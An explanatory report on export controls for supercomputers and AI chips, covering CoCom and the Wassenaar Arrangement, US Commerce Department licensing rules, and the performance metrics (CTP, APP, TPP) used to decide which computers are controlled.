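# Export controls on supercomputers and AI chips: the Wassenaar Arrangement, national rules and their effect on military AI

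## What supercomputers do for armed forces and how export controls work

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. These laws cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Powerful computers are dual-use because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear warhead. Forty-two states agree on a common list of arms and dual-use items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that dates from 1996 and decides by consensus. Since 2022, the United States and some of its allies have gone beyond that list by restricting sales, mainly to China, of chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI).

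The policy assumes that governments can keep military rivals short of computing power, but the history of one Chinese supercomputing centre suggests this is difficult. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce put the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and six other Chinese organisations on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified American items without a licence (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). It accused them of helping to build supercomputers for China's military. In June 2026 the Shenzhen centre's LineShine system, which runs on Chinese-designed processors, entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in first place (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). It was still first in November (TOP500, 2026).

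So the listing did not stop the centre from getting a leading machine. But LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work, and experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) took the result as a sign of Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency more than of its standing in AI. A computer can be very fast at one kind of arithmetic and ordinary at another, and different military jobs need different kinds.

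### Processors, precision and clusters

A supercomputer consists of many processors that work on one problem at the same time. LineShine, for example, has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, or 13,789,440 cores in all, and each core can follow its own stream of instructions. To simulate the air around a missile, a programmer divides the air into millions of small cells and gives each processor a share of them. Each processor calculates the pressure, speed and temperature in its cells for a tiny step of time, passes the values at the edges to its neighbours, and goes on to the next step. No processor can start a step until its neighbours' values arrive, so the network matters almost as much as the chips. Engineers call a set of computers joined by such a network a cluster.

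Supercomputer speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. AFCEA, an American association for defence communications, defines an "exascale" machine as one that performs at least a quintillion (10^18) of these operations per second at 64-bit precision.

Precision is the number of bits (ones and zeros) that a computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit number holds two or three, depending on the format. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip of a given size can process many more of them. A figure in FLOPS therefore means little unless the precision is also given.

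AI chips take this trade to an extreme. They multiply large tables of numbers at low precision, and most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first made for drawing images. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives figures for two chips designed by the American company Nvidia. The B200 performs about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The B300, a later version that Nvidia rebalanced for AI, performs 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

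Supercomputers and AI clusters have nonetheless become more alike, because both need the same fast memory and networks and AI customers now pay for most of the development. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 276 of the 500 ranked systems contain accelerators, a class of chips that includes GPUs. A Microsoft cloud system built with Nvidia's H100 AI chips ranked seventh. The weapons laboratories are making the same shift. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, runs simulations alongside machine-learning tools for work on the nuclear stockpile (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025), and NVIDIA (2026) has announced that its next AI platform, Vera Rubin, will power a new supercomputer at Los Alamos. A rule that restricts AI chips therefore also restricts many supercomputers.

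The overlap is only partial, as two benchmarks show. In the standard TOP500 test, a machine solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In the mixed-precision test, it can use shorter numbers for most of the work and then correct the result to 64-bit accuracy.

| Machine | 64-bit test (exaflops) | Mixed-precision test (exaflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
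| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora, United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

LineShine gains least because it has no GPUs. It runs entirely on conventional processors, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026). CHIE-4, which SoftBank built from Nvidia B200 GPUs, ranks only 21st at 64-bit precision.

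Software can recover some of the lost precision. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, favours a method that turns each 64-bit number into a whole number and keeps only its remainders after division by several small numbers. The chip multiplies the remainders on its fast 8-bit circuits, and the program then uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem to rebuild the full product. Matsuoka projects from a model that this would raise the B300's maximum speed for 64-bit-grade matrix multiplication from about 1.3 trillion operations a second to about 135 trillion. He concedes exceptions such as the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which is common in physics codes and still runs about five to seven times slower in software than the chip's memory would allow.

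Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about emulation in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*. They write that many scientific programs need 64-bit accuracy, and that emulation can cover a narrower range of very large and very small numbers than real 64-bit hardware and may round differently. They list division and square roots among the open problems. Even so, a weapons designer could do useful work on a chip with a low 64-bit rating, at least where the job is mostly matrix multiplication.

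### What armed forces compute

Nuclear weapons work is the oldest military use of supercomputers. The United States stopped underground explosive tests in 1992. Modelling and simulation have since been central to keeping its warheads reliable, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). The largest of these calculations take months. The National Academies' *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With Business as Usual* (2023) lists the survival of weapons during atmospheric re-entry and the ageing of plutonium among the problems that will need machines beyond exascale. Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported in May 2026 that supercomputers at Sandia National Laboratories simulate the flight of hypersonic nuclear weapons and the effect of one warhead's detonation on another nearby.

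This work needs 64-bit arithmetic because each time step starts from the results of the one before, so small rounding errors can build up and spoil the answer. Sandia's managers told Nellis that they worry about where their future chips will come from, because the big designers now build for AI. The laboratory is testing processors from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup. *High-performance computing at a crossroads*, published in *Science*, similarly warns that ordinary commercial chips may stop being suitable for traditional modelling.

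A state can build nuclear weapons without a supercomputer. American scientists designed the warheads in the current US stockpile decades ago, using live tests and computers less powerful than a modern phone. Simulation matters most to a government that wants to change its designs, or remain confident that old ones work, without live tests.

Conventional weapons call for much the same physics, such as how air and heat flow over a missile or how a hull or airframe bears stress. About 60 specialists from government, industry and universities met in 2016 to assess China's progress. Their report, NSA-DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), describes supercomputing as vital to many, "perhaps almost all", modern weapons, and names ships, aircraft, missile defence, precision strike and hypersonics. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, used nearly the same words in 2021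 to justify listing the Shenzhen centre. The claim should be treated with some caution, because the people at the meeting included buyers and sellers of these machines and were asking for a surge of public investment.

Encryption is also on the 2016 list, and code-breaking needs different arithmetic. It works on whole numbers and single bits, and an approximate answer is useless, so a machine's FLOPS figure is a poor guide to how well it can break codes. A common type of secret key has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. A machine that tried a quintillion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so code-breakers look instead for short keys, guessable passwords and flaws in the method. Password guessing can also be split into independent pieces, so scattered, cheap processors can do it without a fast network.

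Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Small errors in each adjustment tend to cancel out, so 16 or fewer bits per number are usually enough. The obstacle is the amount of computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. One chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that peak, would need roughly 500 years. Ten thousand such chips would need 18 days, provided that the network can carry their constant exchange of results.

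Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Each new token takes about two operations per parameter, and at 8 bits per parameter a model with 70 billion parameters fills 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large AI chip. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle can carry a much smaller model on a much smaller chip. Serving thousands of users at once does require a large cluster, and so does running models that work for hours on one task. Still, a chip shortage hurts an army that wants to train its own large model more than an army that copies a finished one, and anyone can download some capable models for free.

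The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs dual-use export controls within the US Commerce Department, began the present AI chip controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In that rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing for nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, the analysis of battlefield effects, signals intelligence, jamming, and faster military planning and logistics. A year later, BIS (2023) added uses of large trained models, including automatic target recognition, unmanned combat systems and cyber attacks. Both lists are a government's account of a danger, and the evidence for what China's armed forces actually do with American chips needs to be assessed separately.

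### One order, from listing to licence

Suppose an American manufacturer gets an order for 64 servers, each with eight AI chips, from a data-centre company in Malaysia whose parent company has its headquarters in Shanghai. The terms below come from the October 2023 rule, and licensing policy has changed since.

The manufacturer first looks for the servers on the Commerce Control List, the American catalogue of dual-use items, where the relevant entries are 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. An entry covers only products above a threshold. In 2023 the threshold for the strongest chips was a Total Processing Performance of 4,800. This score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the servers count as listed items.

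Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination, and Malaysia was outside the groups of countries for which the 2023 rule required one. The manufacturer still has to apply for one here because of the buyer's parent company. BIS had learned that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it extended the requirement to buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

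The manufacturer also has to check who will receive the servers and how they will be used. If the buyer is on the Entity List, even ordinary goods may need a licence. If the manufacturer knows that the servers will go into a supercomputer in China, a separate control from 2022 applies. A seller cannot avoid these checks by choosing not to find out, because BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that call for further questions. The 2023 rule added five more.

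BIS then decides on the application with other departments, starting from a stated presumption. In 2023 it presumed denial for advanced chips bound for China, and approval for most other destinations unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. BIS would probably have denied this order. In less sensitive cases, officials can ask for assurances. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) revised its computer rules, for example, it required applicants to enclose a security plan signed by the end user for exports of high-performance computers to certain countries.

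A manufacturer that shipped anyway would risk prosecution. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Congress passed it, allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for a wilful violation. Officials can also impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and can bar the company from exporting.

Export controls can depend on the product, the buyer or the intended use. An item control covers a product for every buyer in a given country, including hospitals as well as missile institutes. Sellers can tell from a data sheet whether it applies, but engineers can design a chip to fall just below the threshold. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is and can cover ordinary goods, but a listed organisation may order through an unlisted company. End-use controls address the concern about weapons most directly, but they are the hardest to apply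 because they generally depend on what the seller knows about the intended use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian research and industry to the armed forces, makes this harder to find out. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave that as a reason in 2022 for requiring Americans to get a licence before they help with advanced chipmaking in China, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for.

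## How the Wassenaar Arrangement agrees a common list

The Commerce Control List is part of American law, but much of its wording comes from negotiations with other governments. They negotiate because a control by one country achieves little if the buyer can order the same machine elsewhere. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies could each block individual sales by the others for this reason. Wassenaar Arrangement members agree only on what to control, and each government decides for itself who may buy.

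### CoCom and the power to block a sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. Its members, fifteen by 1953, coordinated an embargo against the Soviet Union, its allies and China without signing a treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement whose members had no legal duty to follow its decisions and kept its business secret.

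CoCom had one list for arms, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country asked its own government for an exception. The government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where every member had to agree. Members approved most requests. In 1977 they approved 836 of 1,087 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 rejected cases. Computers accounted for well over half of the approved exceptions by value.

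The United States could not refuse every sale, because its allies had their own computer industries. It kept Britain in the system by letting the British sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*. Some disputes went to heads of government. In July 1971 the British prime minister told Parliament that the United States had dropped its objection to the sale of two British computers to a Soviet physics institute, a case he had raised with President Nixon (Hansard, 1971).

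*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives in several countries to reconstruct a sale that went through the whole process. In 1974, the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data and a French oil-survey firm agreed to sell a Cyber 172, a large Control Data mainframe, to a Chinese state trading company for $6.7 million. The computer was meant to process seismic data from offshore oil exploration. France needed American consent in CoCom, and Control Data also needed an American export licence.

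Safeguards were the main obstacle, because American officials wanted assurance that the computer would not be used for military work and China refused on-site inspections. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set conditions that the Chinese buyer would not accept. Control Data then proposed a technical service agreement, offering to station one person at the site for eighteen months and possibly send others later. The buyer agreed in principle but did not give the technician unrestricted access. American officials also accepted a letter about the computer's use in place of a formal end-user statement. In October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the sale and the American delegate in Paris withdrew the objection. Control Data delivered the machine in September 1979, more than five years after negotiations began.

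An American task force had already studied how much such safeguards could achieve with large IBM computers that Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, wanted for its reservations. The task force's report accompanies *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975), which Ellsworth, a senior Pentagon official, sent to the commerce secretary. CoCom's normal limit was a processing data rate of 32, and the two largest computers in the plan each rated 43. The task force considered disabling the floating-point circuits, which weapons designers need, but every modification was either too costly for IBM or easy for Soviet engineers to reverse. It suggested cutting the number of disk drives from 48 to 24 and limiting the training of Soviet staff.

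The task force thought that, with these and other measures, the United States could be reasonably effective at deterring and detecting significant military diversion. Intourist would use the system to book travellers' hotels, and the task force found no way to stop the KGB, the Soviet security service, from also using it to watch those travellers. Ellsworth had serious doubts about approving the sale.

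The United States was stricter with the fastest machines. Under President Carter, it refused a licence for a Cyber 76, a Control Data supercomputer bound for Moscow, although the company had offered to have its own technicians there. Time reported that Pentagon scientists were alarmed because the United States was using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to decipher codes and interpret satellite data. Governments later also restricted who could use supercomputers. A meeting record in the State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) mentions an existing international regime that denied access to nationals of the countries under CoCom's embargo.

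The embargo loosened as the Cold War ended. In August 1990 the Commerce Department let Control Data ship six Cyber 960 mainframes to the Soviet Union for work on nuclear reactor safety. The company called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990). The next year CoCom halved its list of controlled industrial goods, and Tech Monitor reported that companies could now sell the Cyber 960 without a licence. CoCom dissolved in 1994.

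### What changed in 1996

Thirty-three states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 and named it after the Dutch town where they negotiated it. The United States was still worried about Russia. A British diplomatic memo in NonPro Archive's *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023) includes a State Department list of highly sensitive items for a "side agreement", under which members would not supply these items to Russia and other sensitive destinations. However, in the public founding text, the Initial Elements of July 1996, members declared that the Arrangement was not directed against any state or group of states.

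The Arrangement is a political commitment with no court and no penalties. Its members promise to control the items on the common lists, but the Arrangement describes the decision to allow or refuse a sale as "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members cannot veto each other's exports, so one could license a listed supercomputer for a Chinese university without breaking any Wassenaar rule, even if every other member would have refused.

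In place of the veto, members report to each other. How much they report depends on where an item sits in the List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies:

| Part of the list | Licences refused | Licences granted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic List | Summary twice a year | No routine report |
| Sensitive List | Individual report within 60 days | Summary twice a year |
| Very Sensitive List | Individual report within 60 days | Summary twice a year |

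The Very Sensitive List is a subset of the Sensitive List, and members also promise "extreme vigilance" over the items on it. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a Sensitive item to a company in a non-member state, it has to tell the other members within 60 days. Italy can still license the same sale, which Germany could have stopped under CoCom. If Italy does so within three years of the refusal, it has to tell the other members too.

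These reports cover only exports to non-members, so they include refusals to sell to China, which is not a member, but not refusals to sell to Russia, which is. Membership also formally gives Russia access to what the others report about China.

The dual-use list has nine categories. Category 3 covers electronics, including chips and the equipment for making them, and Category 4 covers computers. Within each category, a letter marks the kind of item: A for finished equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop, make or use something. Wassenaar's entry 4.A.3 for digital computers becomes 4A003 in the American and European Union (EU) lists, so a company can follow one item through several legal systems. Entries in Categories 3 and 4 can also appear in the Sensitive annexes, which changes how members report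 on those items, but members have to control them in any case.

According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a member must have rigorous national export controls and belong to or follow the main agreements on nuclear, chemical and missile proliferation. Existing members admit new ones by consensus. They admitted India in 2017, and the only other members in Asia are Japan and South Korea, if Russia and Türkiye count as European. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member.

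### One amendment, from proposal to law

A member government starts the process by proposing a change to an entry. Technical specialists discuss the proposal in the Experts Group, which meets in Vienna during the year, and try to agree on wording that an exporter or customs officer can apply. They consider whether the item matters militarily, whether non-members also make it, and whether governments can control it in practice. The Plenary of all members normally makes the final decision in December. The list has no legal force by itself, so each member then has to change its own law.

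In December 2021 members raised the threshold for digital computers from 29 to 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS, a measure based mainly on 64-bit speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the change in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Some commercial servers with 32 processor sockets were already close to the old limit and would probably exceed it with 2022 processors. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories were buying more of these servers for their databases. Members chose 70 to allow for a few years of growth before they would have to raise the limit again.

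Members apparently agreed the 2021 changes without their usual meeting in Vienna. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) says that, because of the pandemic, the 2022 plenary was the first since 2019. BIS, however, attributes the 2021 changes to a plenary meeting.

The United States put the changes into law in two parts. In August 2022 BIS added four technologies it considered urgent under a separate American law on emerging technology. It published the rest, including the new computer threshold, on 24 February 2023. The threshold took effect later because the President must notify Congress 60 days before changing the level at which computer exports to certain countries need a licence. The Commerce Department had sent its report on 13 January, so the change took effect on 14 March 2023, about fifteen months after members agreed it.

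BIS expected no change in the number of licence applications. The new figure only kept pace with the market, so that sellers of ordinary servers would not newly need licences. Other amendments in the same rule relaxed controls for similar reasons. For example, members removed certain silicone fluids from the list after market research showed that non-members had learned to make them.

BIS also used the rule to make changes of its own, raising limits that Wassenaar had not set. American companies need permission to share controlled know-how with foreign nationals, even inside the United States, unless an exception applies. BIS widened one of these exceptions, for computer technology, after consulting industry groups.

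In the EU, the European Commission updates one list for all member states, and the European Parliament and the Council each have two months to object (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026). Changes that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2024 took effect in the EU on 15 November 2025 (University of Liège export-control newsletter, 2025). This delay matters more for AI chips than for goods such as parachutes, because a new generation of chips can reach the market while governments are still writing the previous year's list into law.

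### Consensus after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They keep their discussions confidential, and the chair's annual statement lists what they agreed but not who opposed which proposals.

Updating the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list became much harder after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, in February 2022. Most of the other members imposed sanctions on Russia but still needed its agreement to change the list.

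Members added items to the list in 2024, so the law firm Akin overstates the case in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) when it writes that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since 2022. The European Commission was more careful in its January 2024 White Paper on Export Controls. According to National Law Review, it referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

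Other members' later actions support the Commission's account. In May 2025 the EU's member states confirmed commitments to control items that Wassenaar had not adopted, and the EU then added quantum computers and very fast chips to its own list. A large group of members wanted these controls and could not get them through the Plenary. This is good evidence that proposals were blocked but weaker evidence of who blocked them, since no public record shows how each government responded to each proposal.

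Members have continued to agree on other controls. In 2024 they adopted controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). They also clarified entries on directed-energy weapons, control systems for submersibles, and wafers that already carry the crystal layers used to make certain chips.

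The following year's changes were more modest. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists clearer or updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. Neither year's statement mentions any new control on AI chips or powerful computers.

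The Plenary still maintains the list and adds some new controls, but it has not adopted those that matter most for AI. Russia is probably not the only obstacle. An entry for AI chips would also need the support of the other members, including governments that do not want to restrict trade with China. Even if every member agreed to the entry, each could still approve sales to China.

### Whether to keep or replace it

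Governments that want to keep the Arrangement can cite its shared definitions. Licensing officers in Tokyo, Ottawa and Berlin work from the same technical descriptions, so an exporter does not have to argue in each capital about what counts as a digital computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security also sees a commercial benefit, because American companies compete on equal terms with those in other member states when every member adopts a change.

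Countries outside the Arrangement can also use its lists. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, told a conference in Geneva in August 2026 that the lists were a "public good" available to any country. According to his *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), the secretariat's regular outreach covers 45 non-member countries. Molnár has an obvious interest in the institution, but his point about non-members is sound, because a government that wants to start controlling exports can copy a ready-made list.

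Because changes to the list require consensus, Russia can block new entries but cannot remove existing ones if any other member objects. If the other members left, they would have to decide which existing entries to carry over, and to rewrite national laws that refer to the Arrangement. Expelling Russia would not be simple either, because the Initial Elements contain no procedure for it.

The argument for replacing the Wassenaar Arrangement is that only a few countries make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. A group of those countries could include Taiwan and leave out Russia. It could also agree on how to treat particular buyers, which Wassenaar's members have never done, and amend its list several times a year. If it revived CoCom's rule that all members must approve any exception, a member could no longer profit by selling what the others had refused to sell.

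CoCom's history gives reasons for caution about this plan. The United States built it when Western Europe depended on American aid, which came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, more than three times the region's trade with the East. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment thought the United States had lost this leverage. French officials complained to its researchers that members blocked sales of products they could not yet make and dropped their objections once they could.

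A shared enemy did not guarantee enforcement either. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computerised machine-tool controls that CoCom's rules clearly restricted. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet plants until 1984. Members disagreed about China even more than about the Soviet Union. Gong found that in 1968 the American delegation wanted to bar all computers on CoCom's list from China, while Japan and Britain wanted to relax the rules. A new group without Russia would still have to settle a similar disagreement.

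In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed that the EU keep following Wassenaar's lists and add items that most members want to control but one or more have blocked. EU governments first commit to controlling an item, and the Commission then uses its ordinary powers to put it on the EU list. This gets around a veto without anyone leaving the Arrangement, and the new entries can keep the familiar categories and technical language, but it binds only the governments that take part. Akin notes that several European countries had already introduced their own controls while they waited, and warns of a patchwork of rules inside the EU's single market.

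## How the rules measure a computer's power

To tell whether the Wassenaar entry for digital computers covers its machine, a manufacturer has to reduce the design to a single number. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) calls for a rating that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Members have used two such ratings, both of which estimate a theoretical peak from the hardware. Timing the machine on real programs would give a result that depends on the program and on the skill of the person who tuned it. According to the guide, software tuning alone can double a machine's speed on some applications.

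### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 until April 2006, American exporters used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which they expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They began with each computing element, roughly a processor or one of its arithmetic units, and found how many million operations a second it could perform on numbers of each length it supported. They then multiplied each rate by a length adjustment:

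L = 1/3 + (number of bits) / 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter calculated a score for each length and used the highest. A processor that could do either 1,000 million 64-bit operations a second or 2,000 million 32-bit operations a second scored 1,333 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), because its 32-bit score was higher than its 64-bit score of 1,000.

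For a machine with many processors, the exporter counted the fastest one in full and added the rest at a discount. Processors that shared memory counted at 75 per cent. If they had separate memories and special hardware connected them, they counted at 75 per cent up to the 32nd processor, 60 per cent up to the 64th, 45 per cent up to the 256th and 30 per cent after that. A hundred identical processors of this kind scored about 60 times as much as one. Slow connections could reduce the score further, but any link of 20 megabytes a second or more earned full credit, so a machine with an excellent network scored no higher than one with an adequate network.

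By 2004, when the US Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed the controls, CTP was ranking computers badly. Makers of cheap desktop processors had added circuits that handled sound and video using short numbers. CTP counted these operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security found that it overstated how well such systems could do scientific computing by up to a factor of two.

CTP also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. Vector supercomputers usually had memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic circuits busy, while ordinary processors spent much of their time waiting for data. Two machines with the same theoretical peak could therefore do very different amounts of work. The bureau considered vector machines more important for national security, yet CTP rated systems built from off-the-shelf processors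 as equally powerful.

The calculation had also become difficult. It sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and even with them experts could not always agree on the answer. From 1999 onwards people suggested alternatives, from counting processors to including memory and network speed. The American agencies rejected these because they were hard to define or needed still more confidential data.

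### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), came from an advisory committee of American industry and government representatives. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, and the other Wassenaar members accepted it that December. Its unit is the Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), a trillion weighted operations a second. The whole formula is a weighted sum over the machine's processors:

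APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications a processor can complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by its clock frequency and expressed in trillions per second. An instruction that both multiplies and adds counts as two operations. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an R of zero, however fast it is at lower precision.

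The weights are estimates of how much of its peak each kind of machine reaches in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the 0.9 on tests with real applications and on the equation-solving benchmark that TOP500 uses. It called the 0.3 for non-vector machines "a rough approximation" because their efficiency varied widely. A processor gets the 0.9 weight only if it has at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, which are small stores inside the chip that each hold 64 or more numbers. The multimedia circuits in desktop processors did not meet these requirements.

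Two processors from the 2006 guide show how the weights affect APP. An AMD Opteron, an ordinary server processor, ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completed two 64-bit operations per cycle. That gives a peak speed of 0.0052 trillion operations a second and an APP of 0.00156 WT. The vector processor in Cray's X1E supercomputer ran at 1.13 billion cycles a second and completed sixteen operations per cycle. Its peak speed was about three and a half times the Opteron's, but its APP was more than ten times as high, at 0.0163 WT.

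### Which processors count together

A computer's APP usually depends far more on which processors are counted than on their weights. The rules exclude processors that only run disks or screens, and the guide also excludes spares. The rules also exclude combinations joined by a local area network, the general-purpose kind used in offices and data centres. The guide applied this exclusion to common commercial connections, including Ethernet and InfiniBand, so a cluster built with them has the APP of its fastest single server, however many servers it contains. If the processors were joined by a proprietary network, which a supercomputer maker designs for its own machines, the guide counted all of them.

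| Machine in the 2006 guide | Network | Processors counted | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four-processor Opteron servers, any size | Gigabit Ethernet | 4 | 0.006 WT |
| Cray XT3 with 4,096 Opterons | Cray's own | 4,096 | 6.39 WT |
| Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors | Cray's own | 1,024 | 16.6 WT |

The Opterons in the cluster and in the Cray XT3 run at the same speed. Under the 0.75 WT limit that applied in 2006, an XT3 exceeded the limit at 481 processors, while a buyer could add any number of Ethernet servers to a cluster without exceeding it. The cluster did perform worse, because a slow network leaves processors idle, but not a thousand times worse. The rule was partly practical, since a government can track a Cray network, which only one company makes, but cannot track Ethernet.

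Members narrowed the sum again in December 2014 by removing an original provision that counted processors with separate memories together if special hardware connected them, as in the XT3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) describes this change as a simplification that focuses the control on "the more capable shared-memory computer systems". Processors now count as sharing memory only if each can reach any location in the system's memory through hardware alone.

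This change mattered most for the largest machines, which generally divide their memory among thousands of separate nodes. LineShine, the Chinese system at the top of the TOP500 list, illustrates the effect, although it is not an export. Its benchmark speed of 2.198 exaflops, multiplied by 0.3, gives about 660,000 WT if all 45,360 processors count, but less than 15 WT for a single processor. APP uses theoretical peak speed, so the official figures would be somewhat higher. If the nodes do not share memory in the required sense, LineShine's rating depends on how many processors each node contains.

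The list has some protection against buyers ordering a large machine in pieces. It covers electronic assemblies designed to be combined into a computer above the limit, and equipment for joining computers at more than 2 gigabytes a second per link. It exempts passive connections and the standard adapters that attach a computer to a network.

### From 260 MTOPS to 70 WT

In 1998, the United States raised the threshold for its national-security control on computers from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS. For comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the Intel 386, a personal-computer chip from the 1980s, at about 6 MTOPS. By 2002, the threshold for exports to the group of countries that included China and Russia had reached 190,000 MTOPS. A limit of 2,000 would soon have been impractically low, since Intel rates one of its later Itanium server chips at 160,930 MTOPS, about eighty times that limit.

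When members adopted APP, they set the new limit at 0.75 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists several reasons for that number: which computers the Defense and Energy departments bought and used, what governments could realistically control, what speeds countries such as China could reach without importing controlled machines, and how to treat competing products fairly. It pointed especially to Chinese clusters of ordinary processors that were already in the TOP500. The aim was to lift controls on computers that China could match and keep them on the specialised machines that it could not.

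The limit then rose about every two years. It doubled to 1.5 WT in December 2009, and later decisions, including one in December 2015, raised it to 3, 8, 12.5 and then 16 WT. In December 2017 members agreed on 29 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) says this increase was meant to keep up with technology, and forecasts 600 more licence applications a year if the limit did not rise again the next year. Members did not raise it again until December 2021, when they chose 70 WT to accommodate large commercial servers.

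The limit rose 93-fold in sixteen years, from 0.75 to 70 WT, or about 33 per cent a year. The performance of the fastest computer on the TOP500 list rose almost 1,600-fold, from 280.6 teraflops for IBM's BlueGene/L in November 2005 to 442,010 for Japan's Fugaku in November 2021. The limit had followed the performance of large commercial servers. The 93-fold increase understates how far members relaxed the control, because since 2014 the sum has included fewer processors.

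The limits on software and technology for developing or producing computers rose even faster. These have separate entries, which apply at a lower level because a government may be willing to export a machine without teaching the buyer how to make it. In 2005 members set that level at 0.04 WT, based on manufacturers' projections of which chips would be in production by the end of 2007. It is 24 WT in the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a 600-fold increase.

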